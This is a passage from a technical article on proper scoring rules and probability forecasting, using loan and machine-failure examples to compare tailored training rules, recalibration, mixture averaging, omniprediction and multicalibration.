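| Logarithmic | 9.2% | 42.8% |
| 1/c | 8.4% | 40.3% |
| Centred on 5% (α = 2, β = 38) | 3.1% | 19.3% |

The weight 1/c changes little, because the log weight is almost the same near zero. The narrow weight corrects the 5% lender's decisions but makes the 30% lender accept the risky loans. If each lender's two possible losses add up to one, the 5% lender gains 0.03 on every safe loan and the 30% lender loses 0.20 on every risky one. No value of b works for both lenders, because any b that puts the safe report below 5% also puts the risky report below 28%.

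A narrow weight also wastes data if the learner's formula is right. Suppose the learner used the correct gap in t of 3.9 between safe and risky loans, instead of 2. Every strictly proper rule would then lead the learner to the truth with enough data, but under the narrow rule the learner would learn almost entirely from the safe loans, which rarely default. The learner would need about 14 times as many loans as under the log rule to estimate b equally well. With the weight 1/c, the learner would need only about 5% more than under the log rule.

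Hand and Vinciotti designed an artificial example in which tailoring should work. Two inputs locate a point in a square, and the true probability rises with the point's angle above the bottom edge, measured from a corner. The 30% line is therefore at 27 degrees and the 50% line at 45 degrees. A logistic model's lines of equal probability are all parallel, so it can match any one of the true lines but not all of them. Buja and colleagues recreated the example with 4,000 points. The log-trained model's 30% line ran parallel to its 50% line, while training with a rule centred on 30% put the 30% line close to its true place.

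They also tested a rule centred on 90% on 724 records from a well-known diabetes dataset. Over repeated random splits, its costs were clearly lower than those of logistic regression at a threshold of 95%, borderline lower at 90% and slightly higher at 50%. All the splits reuse the same records, so this is weaker evidence about new patients than the number of splits suggests. Vinciotti and Hand applied a local method to bank scorecards, where defaulters are a small minority, and reported better performance than standard methods.

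The gain was less reliable in Elliott and colleagues' small samples. In 13 of 20 combinations of rule and world, matching the training rule to the grading rule beat training under the log rule in more than half of runs. Matching helped most when the model's form was wrong and the matched fit was also less noisy. With the weight 1/c in world 3, for example, it did better in 80% of runs. Buja and colleagues expect flexible models to gain less than linear ones because they have fewer errors to redistribute.

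Someone worried about rare events might choose a rule with even more weight at the extremes than the log rule. The rule that Buja and colleagues derived from boosting, a way of combining many simple models, has weight ½(c(1 − c))^(−3/2). In Elliott and colleagues' world 4, its fitted slope implies a 2.0% chance of the rarer outcome at x = 10, closer to the true 4.1% than the log rule's 1.3%. The weight 1/c gives 0.2%, because it is largest near c = 0, where the event is unlikely, and the rarer outcome in that world is that the event does *not* happen. The boosting rule is also more sensitive to bad records. The clerk's false record of a one-in-a-million event, which added a penalty of 13.8 under the log rule, would add about 1,000. For densities, the market forecasts trained on one tail of returns similarly scored better in that tail but much worse elsewhere.

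### Correcting the reports afterwards

Recalibration adjusts the learner's reports without changing the training rule. The designer sets aside some data, finds how often the event happened for each reported probability, and replaces the report with that frequency. The log learner's 9.2% becomes 2% and its 42.8% becomes 50%, so both lenders make the right decision on every loan.

With enough data, this correction cannot make any user worse off on average, a guarantee that tailoring lacks. This is because no single report for a group of cases scores better on average than the group's frequency under any proper rule, including one that counts losses at only one threshold.

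Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, asked when training makes this step unnecessary. Let f be the learner's report and y the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Consider adjustments that replace f with f + h(f), where h is smooth in the sense that it never changes faster than f does. Under the Brier rule, an adjustment lowers the expected penalty by

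2E[(y − f)h(f)] − E[h(f)²].

The smooth calibration error, K, is the largest possible value of E[(y − f)h(f)] with h between −1 and 1. It is zero only if the reports are perfectly calibrated. G is the most that any smooth adjustment can lower the penalty.

1. The second term can only reduce the gain, so G ≤ 2K.
2. Take the h that achieves K and shrink it to Kh. The gain is then at least 2K² − K², so G ≥ K².

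If no smooth adjustment can lower the Brier penalty by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar result for the log rule, with the adjustments applied to t instead of the probability. A learner can meet either condition and still be far from the truth in other ways.

Logistic regression can fail this test. In one of their examples, half the cases are negative, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true chance of a positive is 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. The best logistic curve under the log rule climbs from 19% to 81% across the middle range, where the true chance stays at 50%. The model cannot flatten that part of the curve without losing accuracy at the ends.

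A deep neural network can represent many such adjustments with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why well-trained networks are often calibrated, though they call this part of the argument informal. The result concerns expected penalties, so it does not guarantee calibration for a network that has memorised its training set. They think such memorisation explains why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated.

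In the same example, a learner that reports 50% for every case is perfectly calibrated. If a positive case is a pipe that will burst, a quarter of the pipes are certain to burst and another quarter are certain not to, but the 50% report doesn't identify any of them. The miscalibrated logistic curve does, since it gives every pipe that is certain to burst a probability above 81%. Recalibration uses only the reported probability, so it cannot separate cases that received the same one.

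### Letting the learner report more

A learner that must treat the machine part and its backup as independent cannot report that each fails 10% of the time and both fail together 5% of the time, but a weighted average of two of its reports can. The average gives 80% of the weight to "neither part ever fails" and 20% to "each part fails half the time". The chance that both fail is then 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%, and the chance that exactly one fails is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, which are the true values. The average naturally describes a machine that has a power surge one day in five, where each part independently has a 50% chance of failing on surge days and neither fails on other days.

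Mixing can't fix every error. Any average of these reports gives a double failure a probability of at least the square of the single-part failure rate, so mixing doesn't help if the two parts never fail together. In that case, the log learner's best mixture is still the single report of 10% per part, which assigns a 1% chance to a double failure that can't happen.

Marsden and colleagues studied mixing as a way to speed up slow learning. They used Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm, which weights each parameter setting by e^(−η × its total penalty so far) and reports the weighted average of the settings' probabilities. The constant η depends on the scoring rule. For the log rule, η equals 1 and the method is the same as Bayesian updating from equal starting weights.

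With d parameters and n cases, the expected penalty exceeds that of the best single setting by at most about 5d ln n / n, however wrong the family is. When a learner must instead answer with a single setting, misspecification can make this excess shrink more slowly as n grows, under both the log and quadratic rules. No method can do much better than the 5d ln n / n bound, because the excess is at least of order d/n even when the family is correct.

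The gain is in speed. Marsden and colleagues also prove that if one setting is clearly best, the aggregated report approaches that setting's report as data accumulate. On the machine, the aggregated report would end up at a 1.0% chance of a double failure, even though the 80/20 mixture is exactly right. To find that mixture, the designer has to train the two rates and their shares together by scoring the averaged report. Marsden and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently in general.

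The full algorithm takes a lot of computation, so the experiments instead fitted the model to 10 or 20 random subsets of the data and averaged the fits, giving more weight to those with lower penalties. In one test, a logistic model had to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, with typed digits making up 0%, 5% or 20% of the data. As the share of typed digits rose, the best single fit got worse while the average stayed stable. This supports averaging as a precaution that takes little computation, but it doesn't test the guarantee.

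### One predictor for many users

An omnipredictor is a single predictor that gives every user, whatever their loss function, an expected loss nearly as low as the best model in a chosen comparison class could give that user. The best model in that class may differ from user to user.

Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, build one for yes-or-no questions. They rely on the fact that a predictor that does well at every threshold does well under every bounded proper rule. With two thresholds, their method works like this:

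1. For each threshold, train a specialist that minimises the loss there and nowhere else.
2. If the specialists' verdicts on a case are compatible, report a probability that agrees with both.
3. If one says the chance is above the high threshold and the other says it is below the low one, look up past cases with the same contradiction and report how often the event happened.

For the loans, the 5% specialist could set b = −4 and report 1.8% and 11.9%, and the 30% specialist could set b = −2 and report 11.9% and 50%. Together, their reports place safe loans below 5% and risky ones above 30%. A combined report of, say, 2% and 40% serves both lenders, which no single b could do.

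Gibbs and Tibshirani extend this to a grid of thresholds. Their method's excess loss shrinks as 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate for serving just one user. In simulations and on sales data, it did about as well as more complicated methods that randomise their predictions.

The guarantee depends on the comparison class. If no model in the class uses a borrower's existing debts, the omnipredictor may miss every default that those debts would have revealed. A guarantee relative to the true probabilities would need far too much data. With k inputs, n training examples and a true probability that varies smoothly with the inputs, the worst-case error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(k+2)). With ten inputs, halving the error takes 4,096 times the data. The guarantee also covers only bounded rules, so it excludes the log rule unless the designer caps the penalty.

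Multicalibration is an older way to reach the same goal. It requires reports to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, as well as overall. A lender's learner that reports 26% for every loan is calibrated overall, but it isn't multicalibrated if "risky loans" is one of the groups. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* shows that, if the groups match the losses and the comparison class, the omniprediction error is at most twice the multicalibration error.

 

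That protection requires more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that the number of cases needed for a multicalibration error of ε grows as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Omniprediction also takes a lot of data when there are more than two outcomes. The method in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) needs about 1/ε^(k+1) cases for k outcomes.

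| Goal | Cases needed, up to constants and logarithms | Extra data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 8 times |
| Omniprediction, yes-or-no, bounded rules | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| Omniprediction, ten outcomes (Hu and colleagues' method) | 1/ε¹¹ | 2,048 times |

Until recently, the methods that reached the 1/ε³ rate gave randomised predictions, so two borrowers with identical files could receive different reports. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, removed the randomness without needing more data. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, studied a weaker goal, which requires overall calibration and the right average in each group. This goal is enough for many uses and can take less data than multicalibration, but meeting it with a deterministic predictor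 can take more data than with a randomised one.

Computing time is a separate obstacle, because a large class has too many models to check one by one. The black-box reduction (2026) turns an ordinary online learning program into a multicalibrated one that is efficient whenever the original is. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) works out how much data a learner needs if it can access the class only through a reasonable number of ordinary training runs.

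In *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*, Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026) prove that an omnipredictor for yes-or-no questions needs only one weighted sum of the inputs passed through one rising curve, whereas earlier constructions combined about 1/ε² such curves. With the right weights and curve, it matches every linear model with weights up to a given size, under a broad family of proper rules at once. Under each rule, these linear models use that rule's matching output function, which is logistic for the log rule and a straight line for the Brier rule, so the theorem doesn't cover a logistic model trained under the Brier rule. For two or three outcomes, about 1/ε² cases are enough to learn the predictor, but this result excludes the uncapped log rule, and the paper gives no efficient algorithm for general inputs.

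### Choosing a remedy

For a single known decision, such as the 5% lender's, a tailored rule is worth trying if the model is simple and there are many examples near the threshold. The lender can train one model under the log rule and others under weights of different widths, then compare their actual costs on fresh cases. The lender should keep the tailored model private or attach a warning about its threshold, because its reports look like ordinary probabilities to everyone else.

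A public forecaster with many unknown users should start with recalibration, which takes little work and favours no threshold over another. If the learner gives the same report for cases that its inputs could separate, the forecaster needs a richer model or an omnipredictor. For yes-or-no questions, an omnipredictor needs little more data than ordinary training. For questions with many outcomes, it needs so much more that log loss with a flexible model is more practical.

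Rare disasters are the hardest case, because most of these guarantees are too loose to help. Suppose a user's threshold is 0.1%, so the loss is 0.001 for a false alarm and 0.999 for a miss, and the true chance is 0.5%. Never taking precautions gives an average loss of about 0.005, five times the loss from always taking them. An omnipredictor with an error of 0.01 could still recommend never taking them. Lowering the error to 0.001 would take on the order of a million cases. Recalibration also needs many cases. When the true chance is 0.1%, a forecaster needs about 10,000 cases to see ten events, and even then the estimated frequency is typically off by about a third.

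A tailored rule would only make the learner depend more heavily on those few events. It is usually better to keep the log rule, which at least penalises very low reports, and change the model so that it can learn about the disaster from more common events. If the machine's owner records power surges, the learner can estimate how often they happen and how often each part fails during one. Surges and single failures are both more common than double failures, and if the parts fail independently during a surge, the learner can combine these estimates to get the probability of a double failure.
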